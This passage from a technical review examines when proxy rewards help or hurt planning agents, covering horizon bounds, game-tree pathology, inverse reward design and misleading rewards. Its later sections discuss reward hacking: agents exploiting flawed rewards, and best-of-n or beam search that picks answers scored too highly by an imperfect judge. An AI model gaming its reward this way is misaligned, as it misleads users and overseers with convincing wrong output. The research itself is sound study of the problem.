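The study by Bratman and colleagues is the most direct evidence on the question, since both agents get the same time for each decision and the proxy agent's search counts toward that time. But they built the foraging worlds to illustrate particular limits, and chose reward terms that suited those limits. The term for distance from the food guides the planner toward it, much like the corridor's bonus for steps to the right. A designer facing an unfamiliar task would need time to discover such terms, and the comparison doesn't count that time.

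The critics also let the agent learn in a way that the planner on the true objective can't. When the model is given, that planner plays its last game of Othello the same way as its first, while the other agent has adjusted its reward over thousands of games. Those games were all against a single opponent, so the learned weights may partly exploit that opponent's habits. A fairer comparison would give the planner on the true objective the same time to learn something else. Bratman and colleagues claim only that rewards are worth learning, as values and policies are, not that they are the best thing to learn.

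No independent group appears to have repeated these experiments. The Michigan group's own 2013 study of reusing proxies across tasks had consistent results, but it also used small worlds.

The closest later test on problems that the Michigan group did not design is the Atari study by Guo and colleagues. In that study, search with the learned bonus outscored two more extensive searches in 15 of 25 games. In the median game, it scored 26% more than the better of the two. In Star Gunner it scored 25 times as much, and in Robotank less than half as much. It lost six of the other ten games by less than 15%.

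However, Guo and colleagues tested only one decision time, so their results don't show where a crossover would lie. They also didn't count training time. If training takes a million decisions and the agent then makes a million more, counting training doubles the average time per later decision. If the agent makes ten million more, it adds a tenth.

The racing controllers of Rickenbach and colleagues come closer to showing a crossover. The table combines the controllers' lap times and computing times for the simpler car model.

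| Cost function | Horizon (steps) | Computing time per decision | Lap time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-set | 5 | 60 ms | 9.10 s |
| Learned | 5 | 61 ms | 8.39 s |
| Hand-set | 10 | 102 ms | 8.56 s |
| Learned | 10 | 103 ms | 8.33 s |
| Hand-set | 18 | 196 ms | 8.36 s |
| Hand-set | 25 | 287 ms | 8.29 s |

*Lap times of controllers from the study by Rickenbach and colleagues. Both learned costs imitate the 25-step controller.*

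The five-step controller with the learned cost beats the ten-step controller with the hand-set cost, which takes about 1.7 times as long to compute. The ten-step controller with the learned cost also beats the 18-step controller with the hand-set cost. Of the controllers with the hand-set cost, only the 25-step one drives faster than both learned versions, so the crossover lies between 196 and 287 ms of computing time per decision. Computing times vary a lot between decisions, and all the averages exceed the 30 ms between the simulated car's control steps, so they are useful for comparing the controllers but don't show that any of them could race in real time with this software.

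With a more detailed tyre model, the learned cost was a weaker substitute for planning depth. At 12 steps, the controller took 12.8 seconds per lap with the learned cost and 20.4 with the hand-set cost. But with the hand-set cost, the lap time fell to 12.2 seconds at 25 steps and 9.9 at 45. Each decision took 133 ms at 12 steps and 704 ms at 45.

The designer can also reuse the learned cost from one training run on several tracks. With the simpler car model, the five-step controller using the learned cost came within 1% of the long-horizon controller's lap times on two tracks not used in training. With the detailed tyres, the 12-step controller using the learned cost still beat the one using the hand-set cost at the same horizon on those tracks, but it was 38% and 48% slower than the long-horizon controller.

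However, the long-horizon controller also uses a proxy, so this doesn't quite compare a proxy with the true objective. The designer wants fast laps, but the hand-set cost rewards progress along the track and penalises steering and distance from the centre line. This cost works better with a longer horizon, which suggests that it is a reasonable proxy, but a deep search on lap time itself might produce even faster laps.

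None of these three studies tested a learned leaf evaluation. The planner in the small foraging world searched every possibility up to its horizon, so Sorg and colleagues' result on exact search applies, which says that with a correct model, no reward could beat the best leaf evaluation. The 0.22 ms crossover therefore doesn't rule out that a learned leaf evaluation would do as well as the proxy, or better if it took less time to learn.

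With UCT, general rewards may have an advantage over a leaf evaluation because of errors inside the search, but the leaf evaluation can take much less computation. In a trajectory of 25 moves, the planner computes a proxy reward 25 times and a leaf value only once. If the computation involves a neural network, the time saved could allow many more trajectories. An equal-time test would have to let the planner with the leaf evaluation use that time, and also count the time both agents spend learning.

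## Does deeper planning on the true objective always help?

No, deeper planning helps only while the planner's predictions stay accurate enough to tell good plans from bad ones. If the agent has learned its model from limited data, a shorter planning horizon can do better on the true objective, even with unlimited decision time. The same can happen with a perfect model if the search samples too few outcomes or uses inaccurate value estimates at its leaves.

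### Planning with a smaller discount

Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, separate two discount factors. The designer judges the agent with γ_eval, but the planner chooses actions with a smaller discount, the guidance discount γ. This gives the planner a rough horizon of 1/(1 − γ) steps, which is 100 steps at 0.99 and 2 steps at 0.5. Unlike a fixed planning depth, this limit still gives distant rewards some weight. In the corridor, a planner that solved its model exactly with γ at 0.5 would still walk to the food, since no nearer reward competes with it.

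The agent in their analysis knows the rewards but not where its actions lead. It tries every action n times in every state and builds a model by counting the results. It then finds the policy that would be best in the model under γ, and follows that policy in the real world. Its loss is how much less it collects than the best policy, measured with γ_eval from the state where the gap is largest. With probability at least 1 − δ,

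```
loss ≤ R_max · (γ_eval − γ) / ((1 − γ_eval)·(1 − γ))                    [short sight]
     + 2·R_max / (1 − γ)² · √( ln(2·|S|·|A|·|Π_γ| / δ) / (2n) )         [limited data]
```

R_max is the largest possible reward, |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and |Π_γ| is the number of candidate policies.

The short-sight term is the loss from giving later rewards too little weight. It is zero when γ equals γ_eval, and more data can't reduce it. The limited-data term is the loss from errors in the model, so it shrinks as n grows. It also rises steeply with γ because it contains two factors of 1/(1 − γ). One arises because a longer horizon makes the estimated totals larger, and the other because errors add up over more steps.

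The number of candidate policies also rises with γ. A policy is a candidate if it would be the best one in some possible world with the given rewards. When γ is 0, the planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward whatever its model predicts, so there is only one candidate (if no rewards tie). As γ grows, the predictions matter more and other policies become candidates. Jiang and colleagues prove that existing candidates are never lost. For example, if a policy is best in some world at γ = 0.5, it is also best at γ = 0.9 in a slower version of that world, where every action has an 89% chance of leaving the agent where it is and otherwise works as before. When γ is close enough to 1, there are at least |A|^(|S|−2) candidates, or 256 of the 1,024 possible policies in a world with ten states and two actions. More candidates make overfitting more likely, meaning that a bad policy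 looks best in the model by luck.

A numerical example of the trade-off has ten states, two actions, rewards from 0 to 1, γ_eval = 0.9 and δ = 0.05. All 1,024 policies are candidates, and each policy's loss is at most 10.

| Guidance discount | Horizon (steps) | Short sight | Limited data, n = 1,000 | Total | Limited data, n = 4,000 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2 | 8.00 | 0.66 | 8.66 | 0.33 | 8.33 |
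| 0.67 | 3 | 7.00 | 1.49 | 8.49 | 0.74 | 7.74 |
| 0.80 | 5 | 5.00 | 4.13 | 9.13 | 2.06 | 7.06 |
| 0.83 | 6 | 4.00 | 5.94 | 9.94 | 2.97 | 6.97 |
| 0.90 | 10 | 0.00 | 16.50 | 16.50 | 8.25 | 8.25 |

The total is lowest at a horizon of about 3 steps with 1,000 tries per action, and quadrupling the tries to 4,000 doubles that horizon to about 6 steps.

The bound indicates the direction of the effect but not its size. After 20,000 total tries, it guarantees only that the agent loses no more than 8.49 out of 10. The candidate count, the new part of the bound, also matters less than the accumulation of errors. Increasing the count from one to all 1,024 raises the limited-data term by 43%, while lengthening the horizon from 2 steps to 10 multiplies that term by 25.

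### How the best horizon moves with the data

Jiang and colleagues tested the prediction in 1,000 random worlds with ten states and two actions, where each action could lead to five of the states. The designer's discount was 0.99. The agent built its model from 5, 10, 20 or 50 runs of ten random actions each, then planned exactly with discounts from 0 to 0.99.

As the discount rose, the average loss fell and then rose. The best discount increased with the amount of data in almost every world, but on average it stayed below about 0.65, a horizon of less than three steps. Short-sighted planning does little harm in these worlds, though, because each action can send the agent to any of half the states, so the effect of any one choice soon fades. In a world with one distant goal and small distractions on the way, a horizon of three steps could lead to a far larger loss.

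Another experiment tested UCT, a planner, with an accurate model on a standard problem in which a rover with a noisy sensor collects rocks. UCT simulated 5,000, 20,000 or 100,000 trajectories per decision. The best depth was always intermediate, even though episodes last hundreds of steps, and it grew with the number of trajectories. With few trajectories, a deep search spreads them over so many possible futures that its estimates become unreliable. Longer trajectories also take longer to simulate, so the deep searches would have done even worse if the experiment had fixed the decision time instead of the number of trajectories.

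A fair test therefore compares the proxy with a planner that uses the true objective at the depth where it performs best, which may be less than the maximum the time limit allows. Bratman and colleagues' definition of strong mitigation already allows this, because each planner may use any settings that fit the time limit.

A designer can choose the planning discount by cross-validation. The agent builds a model from part of its data and plans in it with each candidate discount. It then builds a second model from the rest of the data and uses it to score each policy under the designer's discount. In the random worlds, cross-validation performed nearly as well as the best fixed discount for every amount of data. Jiang and colleagues warn that a second model built from little data can favour short-sighted policies, because it leaves out some of the world's randomness.

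### When the agent can't see everything

Their bound treats all worlds of the same size alike. In *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, Lefebvre and Durand (2025) take more of a world's structure into account. They start from the Blackwell discount, which is the value above which the best policy no longer changes. Raising the planner's discount beyond this point gains nothing and only exposes the planner to more of the model's errors. Below it, they bound the loss from short sight by

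```
(δ/2) · κ · (γ_B − γ) / ( (1 − γ_B) · (1 − γ_B·(1 − δ/2)) )
```

Here γ_B is the Blackwell discount and κ is the largest difference in long-run value between two states. δ now stands for how differently the short-sighted and far-sighted choices affect the next state, from 0 (no difference) to 2 (no overlap in where they lead). Short-sighted planning loses little value if the agent's choices barely change what happens next. For example, with γ_B at 0.9, γ at 0.5 and κ at 1, the bound is 4 when δ is 2 and 0.37 when δ is 0.02.

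An agent that can't see the full state has less control over what it observes next, which lowers δ. Lefebvre and Durand tested this in 10,000 random ten-state worlds by making some states look identical to the agent. The Blackwell discount tended to fall as the number of distinguishable states fell from ten to one. When all the states looked identical, the agent did as well by considering only the next reward as by planning further ahead.

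In a second experiment, agents trained to balance a pole on a moving cart with different amounts of sensor noise. Without noise, agents with the largest discount factor (0.98) did best. With moderate noise, agents with smaller discount factors could do better, and with heavy noise, no discount factor worked. These agents learned by trial and error without look-ahead search, so the result is only indirect evidence about planning depth.

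The agents in the random worlds also acted on their latest observation alone. Their loss is measured against the best such an agent can do, and an agent with a memory might do much better by planning further ahead. The theorem on long-run values is loose, and in some worlds with large discounts the values varied more, not less, under partial observability.

### Inferring a reward with a short horizon

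More data doesn't always call for a longer horizon. In inverse reinforcement learning, an agent knows how its environment works but not the reward, so it infers a reward from an expert's choices and plans with it. *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu, 2025) proves a bound for this setting with the same two parts, a loss from planning over a short horizon and an error from limited data, where the data are the expert's choices.

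Xu and colleagues tested two algorithms on four grid tasks, where the expert's discount was 0.99, and counted the states in which the agent chose a different action from the expert. The best discount was below 0.99 for every task and amount of data. As the data increased, the best discount first fell sharply and then rose gradually. They think it starts high because many states have no examples when data is scarce. A long horizon lets the agent extend the expert's choices to those states, and this benefit outweighs overfitting. With a moderate amount of data, overfitting becomes the larger problem.

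Because the agent chooses the reward and the discount together, it only needs a reward that leads to expert-like behaviour at its own horizon, not the expert's true reward. Similarly, a designer choosing a proxy reward for a limited planner needs one that works at that planner's horizon.

### Planners that exploit model errors

A planner that chooses the highest-scoring plan favours plans that its model overrates. Suppose a familiar plan is worth 1 and the model scores it correctly. The planner also considers unfamiliar plans that are all worth 0, but the model's scores for them have random errors with a standard deviation of 1.

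| Unfamiliar plans considered | Chance of choosing one of them | Average value of the choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 0.84 |
| 5 | 58% | 0.42 |
| 20 | 97% | 0.03 |

Searching deeper makes this planner worse. A deeper search considers more plans, and its scores have larger errors because the errors accumulate with each step.

In *EfficientTDMPC*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Evers (2026) looks for planning objectives that are harder to exploit. Evers, Meo and colleagues (2026) also describe the method in a paper with the same main title. The planner controls simulated robots and scores a sequence of actions by adding the rewards that a learned model predicts to a learned leaf value at the end.

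The method changes this score in three ways. It averages the predictions of four learned models, so that a plan can't win because of one model's mistake. It also averages the scores that the plan would get if the search stopped after one step, after two steps and so on up to six. Finally, it can subtract a penalty for disagreement:

```
score = average estimate − β · (uncertainty of the average)
```

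The uncertainty comes from the spread of eight estimates, one for each pairing of the four models with two learned leaf evaluations.

The agent uses this penalty only for plans it won't carry out. When it acts on an overrated plan, it sees the real result and can correct the model. But the method also replans from stored states to train the agent's policy, and the agent gets no real results to correct those plans. Evers found no further improvement from also using the penalty when the agent acts.

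According to Evers and colleagues, the method matches the final performance of its predecessor with 57% fewer steps of experience. It looks six steps ahead instead of three, so better scores don't require a shorter horizon. It is less clear how much each change contributes. The paper reports significant gains from all three, but the thesis's main tests found no significant gain from the extra models or the averaging over depths on their own. The penalty helped a simulated humanoid to walk, but large values of β made a simulated dog run worse.

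Evers also proposes letting the planner choose its depth along with its actions. Suppose looking three steps ahead gives an estimated value of 10 with an uncertainty of 1, and looking six steps ahead gives 12 with an uncertainty of 4. A planner with β at 1 would subtract the uncertainty from each estimate, compare 9 with 8, and use the shorter plan. This is a proposal for future work, with only a small check on a single state of one task.

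### Deeper search, worse moves

Deeper search can also lead to worse decisions when the model is perfect, as in a board game with known rules. In *Pathology on Game Trees*, Nau (1980) reported an infinite class of game trees in which searching deeper makes the choice of move increasingly random. Researchers call this game-tree pathology, and Zuckerman et al. credit Beal with discovering it independently.

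Two years later, Nau (1982), in *An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games*, found this pathology in a game that Judea Pearl had designed for a different purpose. Each square of a board holds a 1 with probability 0.382 and otherwise a 0. Two players take turns cutting the board in half and discarding one half. When one square is left, the player who moved last wins if it is a 1 and loses if it is a 0. A natural leaf evaluation counts the remaining 1s.

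Nau calculated how often a search picks the right move when one move wins and the other loses. With at most seven moves left, deeper search tended to help. In longer games, deeper search increasingly often made the choice worse, until it came within a move or so of the end. This happened even though counting ones becomes much more accurate as the board shrinks.

A simplified model shows how a search can amplify errors. Suppose every position offers two moves and the evaluation independently mislabels 10% of positions. In a lost position, both moves lead to positions that the opponent wins. If the evaluation mislabels either of them, the lost position looks won, which happens 19% of the time. If a won position has only one winning move, a single error can make it look lost. If both moves win, the position looks lost only when the evaluation mislabels both results, which happens 1% of the time.

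In a game like Pearl's, where the final squares are independent, about 24% of won positions have two winning moves. The table compares this with a game where 75% do.

| Levels searched | Lost looks won (24%) | Won looks lost (24%) | Lost looks won (75%) | Won looks lost (75%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 14% | 14% | 6% | 7% |
| 4 | 18% | 20% | 3% | 5% |
| 6 | 22% | 27% | 2% | 3% |

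In this model, small errors shrink with depth if more than half of the won positions have two winning moves, and grow otherwise.

Real games usually resemble the 75% case. A chess player who is a queen ahead can often win with several different moves. According to *Pathology in Heuristic Search* (2008), the most common explanation for pathology is that the early mathematical models left out the similarity between nearby positions. The Chessprogramming wiki describes a simulation in which the pathology could disappear when Nau made neighbouring positions strongly dependent. Zuckerman et al. note that in chess and checkers, programs that searched deeper almost always played better.

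However, similarity doesn't rule out pathology. Neighbouring places on a map are usually alike, but *Thinking Too Much*, a study of single agents finding their way across maps from commercial computer games, found pathology quite common.

These results are consistent with the earlier bound on leaf errors, which relies on a discount to reduce the weight of distant leaves. Pearl's game has no discount and no reward before the end, so a search that stops short of the end depends entirely on its leaf evaluation, however deep it goes.

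### Planning less far or changing the reward

A designer with a bad model can shorten the planner's horizon or change its reward. Shortening the horizon is usually easier because it means choosing one number, and it often saves decision time. A shorter horizon is enough if the model predicts the next few steps well and the rewards within those steps are a fair guide to later ones.

Giving up lookahead is not enough if the model is already wrong about the next step. It would have helped the foraging bird that couldn't see its worm, but the bird would still have done no better than moving at random, and far worse than it did with the bonus for actions not taken recently. In the dark-room world, giving up lookahead would have made the bird perform worse, whereas the penalty for badly predicted states helped.

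The penalty works if the model's errors are concentrated in places the agent can avoid. If the model were equally bad everywhere, every plan of the same length would get the same penalty and the planner's choice wouldn't change. A shorter horizon works better for evenly spread errors, provided they are small over a few steps.

A smaller discount is itself a simple proxy. Planning with γ instead of γ_eval multiplies a reward t steps away by (γ/γ_eval)^t, so lowering the discount from 0.99 to 0.9 cuts the weight of a reward 20 steps away by 85%. This cut depends only on how many steps away the reward is, while a designed reward can discourage the route through the dark room without discouraging an equally long route around it.

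The remedies also differ in how long they stay useful. Errors from limited data shrink as the agent gathers more, so the designer can later lengthen the horizon again. The dark-room errors persist because the bird's model can't represent the room. A changed reward therefore remains useful, and a planner using the true objective may never match it, even with more decision time.

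## When does more planning make a proxy reward harmful?

More planning makes a proxy reward harmful when the extra search finds plans that score well on the proxy but badly on the designer's objective. A shallower planner may never find such plans, so a proxy that works well at one depth can fail when the planner searches one step deeper.

| What goes wrong | Example | Possible remedy | Main cost |
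|---|---|---|---|
| The planner searches deeper than the one the proxy was tuned for | Corridor agent that never eats | Retune the proxy | A new search for every depth |
| The agent meets situations the designer didn't consider | Robot that drives into lava | Treat the proxy as evidence about the objective | Heavy computation and too much caution |
| The proxy misstates an objective that nobody has written down | Language model that picks a convincing wrong answer | Limit the search | Some of the benefit of searching |

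In the optimal reward problem, the designer knows the true objective, so they can test a proxy reward at a new planning depth or in a new situation by running the agent and scoring it on that objective. If nobody has written the objective down, the designer can't run this test, and matching the reward to the planner's limits is only part of the problem.

### A deeper search with the same bonus

In the corridor, the bonus of 0.01 for each step to the right works at planning depths 1 and 2. An agent in cell 9, next to the food, scores 1.01 by eating. If it steps left first, it can't reach the food within two steps, so it eats.

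A planner of depth 3 has another option. It can step left, step right and then eat, which scores

```
0 + 0.999 · 0.01 + 0.999² · 1.01  ≈  1.018
```

The detour earns an extra bonus and delays the food by only two steps, so the agent steps left. In cell 8 its best plan is to walk right and eat, so it returns to cell 9. There it plans again, finds the same detour and steps left. Every plan ends with eating, but the agent carries out only the first step of each plan and never eats.

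The detour increases the agent's proxy return whenever the bonus is larger than the return lost to a two-step delay, which is about 0.002. A bonus of 0.001 would therefore have worked at every depth. But the designer can't discover this by tuning at depth 1, because the agent reaches the food in 10 steps with either bonus. If the discount factor were 1, delay wouldn't reduce the return, and any positive bonus would cause the fault.

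A potential-based bonus removes the fault without such tuning. Let the potential L be 0.01 times the cell number, except at the food, where the episode ends and L is 0. The agent then loses about as much by stepping left as it gains by stepping right again.

| Planning depth | Plain bonus: eat now | Plain bonus: best plan starting left | Potential-based: eat now | Potential-based: best plan starting left |
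|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.010 | 0.000 | 0.910 | −0.010 |
| 2 | 1.010 | 0.010 | 0.910 | 0.000 |
| 3 | 1.010 | 1.018 | 0.910 | 0.908 |
| 5 | 1.010 | 1.026 | 0.910 | 0.908 |

*Scores in cell 9 of the corridor.*

A learning agent behaved much like this one in a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm, which Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) describe in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*. The agent rode a simulated bicycle and got a reward for moving closer to its goal. It learned to circle the goal indefinitely without arriving.

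A designer who keeps the plain bonus has to retune it when the planning depth changes. In the earlier example, trying out a proxy with four parameters took 28 hours. Doing this for ten depths would take 280 hours, or more if the deeper planners take longer per decision. If the depth varies from one decision to the next, the designer also has to store a proxy for each depth. A potential-based reward avoids this retuning and storage, but it can't correct a planner's errors inside the search tree.

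Language models that search for answers also need their search settings retuned when the computing budget changes. *Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling* (2025) varied how often a scoring model checks a partial solution to a maths problem. With a strong language model and a small scorer, checking every step worked best on small budgets, but checking every two to four steps gave more accurate answers on medium and large ones.

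### A misleading score and too little depth

More planning can also help an agent choose well despite a bad proxy. In *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) construct a task in which the agent repeatedly chooses between a good action and a decoy. Either choice is followed by k steps without reward. The next step gives a reward of R_max if the agent chose the good action and zero if it chose the decoy, and the agent then chooses again.

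A planner of depth k can't see the difference, so it breaks the tie with a score for the immediate step. This score prefers the decoy, and the planner earns nothing in the whole episode. If the episode lasts H steps, its loss is at least

```
R_max · ⌊ (H − 1) / (k + 1) ⌋
```

where the brackets mean rounding down. With 25 steps and an R_max of 1, the loss is 12 at depth 1, 6 at depth 3 and 2 at depth 11. Each of these figures belongs to a task built for that depth, and one more step of lookahead would find every reward in it. Breaking ties at random would collect half of the rewards on average, so the misleading score is worse than no score at all.

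Searching more widely with the same score doesn't help. Beam search, for example, keeps only a fixed number of partial plans. If there are more decoys than places in the beam, it drops the good action after the first step.

Wang and colleagues also tested language-model agents that answer questions by following links between facts in a database. Some first steps were traps that scored high immediately but led away from the answer. The tree search in their test simulates several steps ahead, uses a language model to compare whole paths, and replans after each action.

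| Method | Stepped into a trap first | Recovered after first error | Accuracy on one question set |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step at a time | 55.6% | 5.4% | 59.8% |
| Beam search | 71.9% | 11.4% | 63.3% |
| Two-step lookahead | 23.6% | 22.4% | 66.5% |
| Tree search | 17.8% | 29.7% | 71.8% |

*From the experiments of Wang and colleagues. The first two columns cover three question sets. Accuracy is for ComplexWebQuestions, averaged over eight combinations of model and agent framework.*

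Wang and colleagues found that the methods performed about equally well when forced to take a correct first step, and that all of them failed when forced into a trap. This supports their explanation that early mistakes cause most of the difference between the methods.

The size of the difference is harder to interpret. The definition of a trap includes a high immediate score, so a method that follows this score will choose many traps. The tree search also evaluates paths differently from the other methods, so better evaluation may account for some of its advantage. In a text-based household simulation, an agent completed 77.8% of 200 tasks with the tree search and 61.3% without search. But an agent trained by reinforcement learning did practically as well without explicit tree search, reaching 77.4%.

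### Situations the designer didn't consider

A proxy can also become harmful when the planner stays the same and the world changes. Suppose a designer tunes a corridor bonus of 0.001 for steps to the right, and someone then moves the food to cell 0 and starts the agent in cell 5. At depth 4 the search doesn't reach the food, so the agent follows the bonus and walks away from it, while at depth 5 the search finds the food and the agent walks straight to it.

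More depth corrects for the outdated bonus here because the proxy still includes the food reward, but it can't correct for a proxy that leaves out something important. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot whose designer expects only grass and dirt, and rewards it for reaching a target quickly and staying off the grass. This works on maps without lava, but on a map with lava the robot may drive through it. A deeper search could make this worse by finding shortcuts through lava that a shallow search would miss.

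Their remedy is for the robot to treat the proxy as evidence about what the designer wants. They assume that designers tend to choose proxies that work well in the situations they have in mind:

```
P(proxy | objective)  ∝  exp( β · U(proxy, objective) )
```

U is how well the behaviour that the proxy produces in those situations scores on a possible true objective. β is how good the designer is at choosing rewards. The robot starts with a probability for each possible objective and updates it with this formula.

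On a map without lava, an objective that penalises lava and one that ignores it give every proxy the same score. The proxy therefore leaves the robot as uncertain about lava as before. The robot samples possible objectives and plans for the worst of them. If three sampled objectives value lava at −10, 0 and 5, the robot counts it as −10 and drives around it.

The same method handled a second problem, in which two sensors agreed on every terrain in training but disagreed about lava. One sensor identified lava as grass, and the other identified it as the target. A robot that optimized the proxy reward as given could drive to the lava, while the cautious robot drove to a place that both sensors identified as the target.

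In these simulations, a robot using the method entered lava less often than one that optimized the proxy as written. The method also worked when the designer had no label for lava and the robot had only 50 raw sensor readings per cell. It was less effective when the proxy depended on a classifier that could misclassify lava as the target.

Inverse reward design needs a lot of computation, because the robot has to work out how it would have behaved under many other proxies, and each one is a separate planning problem. Planning for the worst case also makes the robot avoid unfamiliar things that might be good, such as a pot of gold. And the method can't find the true objective unless that objective is close to one of the candidates.

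Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that they reverse the usual assumption of the optimal reward problem, because their designer makes mistakes while their agent plans almost perfectly. The idea could in principle also help when an agent starts to plan more deeply. In the corridor, a depth-3 agent that knew the designer had tuned the bonus for depth 1 could infer that the designer wanted it to walk to the food, not to collect bonuses. The lava experiments don't test this, because they model the robot as a nearly optimal planner.

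### Searching against an imperfect judge

Some objectives, such as giving helpful answers, have no agreed formula, so designers must rely on an approximation. A stronger optimiser can exploit errors in the approximation.

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt trained agents of different capability on deliberately flawed rewards. The more capable agents often scored higher on the flawed reward and lower on the true one. In a traffic simulation, the flawed reward was average speed and the true objective was a short average journey. Larger neural networks learned to stop a car before it joined the motorway, which kept the other cars moving fast but left that car stuck.

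In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton used one reward model as a stand-in for human judgement and trained others to imitate it. They then used best-of-n, in which a language model writes n answers and the one that an imitation scores highest is chosen. As n increased, the stand-in's score for the chosen answer rose at first, then fell.

For example, suppose 30% of a model's answers are correct, 69% are obviously wrong and 1% are wrong in a way that fools the judge. The judge scores those that fool it highest, then the correct ones, then the obviously wrong ones. The probability that best-of-n picks a correct answer is 0.99ⁿ − 0.69ⁿ, because it must draw at least one correct answer and none that fool the judge.

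| Answers drawn | Chance of picking a correct one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 30% |
| 5 | 79% |
| 10 | 88% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | less than 0.01% |

The judge mostly helps to avoid obvious mistakes when there are few answers to choose from, but when there are many, the search almost always finds one of the rare answers that the judge scores too highly.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under general conditions, as the search gets stronger, true performance either keeps rising, keeps falling, or rises to a single peak and then falls. The theorem doesn't locate the peak, so a designer still needs some way to measure true performance.

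*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports that, for several reward models, accuracy on school maths problems rose and then fell as the number of scored answers grew. Accuracy kept rising with a more pessimistic scoring method.

Whether more search hurts seems to depend on how familiar the task is to the scorer. In *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026), beam search remained competitive on the kind of maths problem familiar to its scorer. On harder olympiad problems, accuracy began to fall at about five paths with five candidates each. On science questions, it began to fall at about three. Each set had only 100 questions, so the exact turning points are uncertain.

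Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, try to calculate how many candidates a scorer can handle. Let Δ be the difference in quality between a correct candidate and a wrong one, and let σ be the typical size of the scorer's errors. Their limit is

```
n = 1 + exp( Δ² / (2σ²) )
```

The limit is about 2.6 candidates when Δ equals σ, about 8 when Δ is twice σ, and about 91 when Δ is three times σ. The number of candidates the search can usefully consider therefore grows very quickly as the scorer improves.

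The formula assumes that exactly one candidate is correct, however many the search draws. In practice, drawing more candidates usually produces more correct ones. If half of all candidates are correct and Δ equals σ, picking the better-scoring of two raises the chance of a correct pick from 50% to 63%. If scoring errors are normally distributed with the same spread for correct and wrong candidates, this chance keeps rising as the search draws more. An observed decline therefore suggests that the scorer systematically overrates certain wrong answers, as in the example of the fooled judge.

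Dalal and colleagues compared two ways of scoring candidates in beam search on 5,975 questions. One used the language model's confidence in its own text, and the other used a separate model trained to judge reasoning steps. At width k, the search chose among k² candidates at each step.

| Language model | Own confidence: width 1 | Own confidence: width 4 | Trained scorer: width 1 | Trained scorer: width 4 |
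|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 71.3% | 71.4% | 71.7% | 75.1% |
| Llama | 59.7% | 54.3% | 59.2% | 65.4% |
| Mistral | 42.4% | 38.5% | 42.3% | 51.2% |

*Accuracy in the experiments of Dalal and colleagues, with models of 7 to 8 billion parameters.*

The evidence for a difference between the scorers is stronger than the evidence for a decline with the first scorer. For Llama and Mistral, the drop is less than twice its standard error if the two widths are treated as independent samples. The tests stopped at width 4, so they don't show where the trained scorer would begin to fail.

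A designer can look for warning signs before widening the search. In a biology test that scored candidates by the model's own confidence, the top two scores were less than 0.1 apart in 44% of selections, so small errors could decide the choice. Dalal and colleagues also suggest comparing search widths 1 and 2 on a small set of questions with known answers. This takes little computation, but someone has to supply the answers.

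Another way to limit the search is to select less aggressively among candidate actions. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested this with models that turn images and instructions into robot actions. As the number of candidates grew, selection increasingly favoured actions whose scores were too high. With 75 candidates, the researchers tried picking an action at random, giving higher-scoring actions a better chance. They describe the benefit as modest, and no single setting was best for both completing tasks and avoiding safety violations under every type of scoring error.

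Most of these experiments make the search wider, not deeper, so they are evidence about how hard a search can maximise an imperfect score, and only indirectly about planning depth.

### Means treated as ends

A common mistake in specifying an objective is to reward progress towards a goal as though the progress were valuable in itself. Marklund and colleagues study this in a world with three states. The agent spends most of its time in a common state with reward 0. If it tries to leave, it has a small probability ε of reaching an instrumental goal with reward −1. From there it can stay or move to the terminal goal, where it receives a large reward M and then returns to the common state.

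When ε = 0.01 and M = 20, the best policy always moves on and earns an average of 0.19 per step. The worst policy reaches the instrumental goal and stays there, earning −1 per step.

The long-run value V\* is high at the instrumental goal because the terminal goal is only one step away. If V\* is set to 0 at the common state, it is 18.6 at the instrumental goal and 19.8 at the terminal goal. Suppose the designer gives the planner V\* as its reward. The results below come from running the planner from the earlier sections in this world, without a discount.

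| Planning depth | Average per step with the true reward | Average per step with V\* as the reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 0.19 | −1 |

With the true reward, a depth-1 planner accounts only for the instrumental goal's penalty, so it never tries to leave the common state. With V\* as its reward, it acts optimally. But a depth-2 planner with V\* plans to stay at the instrumental goal for one step and then move on, because this collects two high rewards instead of one. It makes the same choice at every step, so it never moves on.

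V\* works perfectly as a leaf evaluation because the planner counts it only once, where the search stops. If V\* is the reward instead, the planner counts it at every step.

Even a small amount of V\* can be harmful. Marklund and colleagues define conflation as using a reward equivalent to

```
(1 − β) · r  +  β · V*
```

where r is the true reward and β is between 0 and 1. With the numbers above, a β of 0.07 is enough to make a planner that maximises its long-run average stay at the instrumental goal. They prove that for any fixed β above 0, a large enough M and a small enough ε produce the worst possible behaviour.

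Designers can introduce this error by accident. A common way to learn a reward is to ask people to compare short clips of behaviour. People may prefer a clip because it ends in a promising position, but the method assumes that they judge only the rewards within the clip. If people judge single steps by how promising the resulting position is, and the comparisons connect all the states, the learned reward is V\* plus a constant.

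In a 2018 study by Ibarz and colleagues, an agent with a learned reward played the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. It had to use a ladder to reach a key, but it stopped at the top and stayed there. The game had both features that Marklund and colleagues consider dangerous: the agent couldn't return to the final reward repeatedly, but it could easily remain in a promising position. But their theorem covers only the three-state world, and they say their definition of conflation is probably too strict for real learned rewards.

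Rewarding the agent for changes in value avoids the problem if the values are exact. With L set to V\*, a potential-based reward makes each action's reward equal to its advantage, which is how much worse the action is than the best one. According to Marklund and colleagues, Knox and colleagues found in 2024 that exact advantages preserve the best policy, but that agents did poorly with learned approximations in several tasks.

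### How much information a safe objective needs

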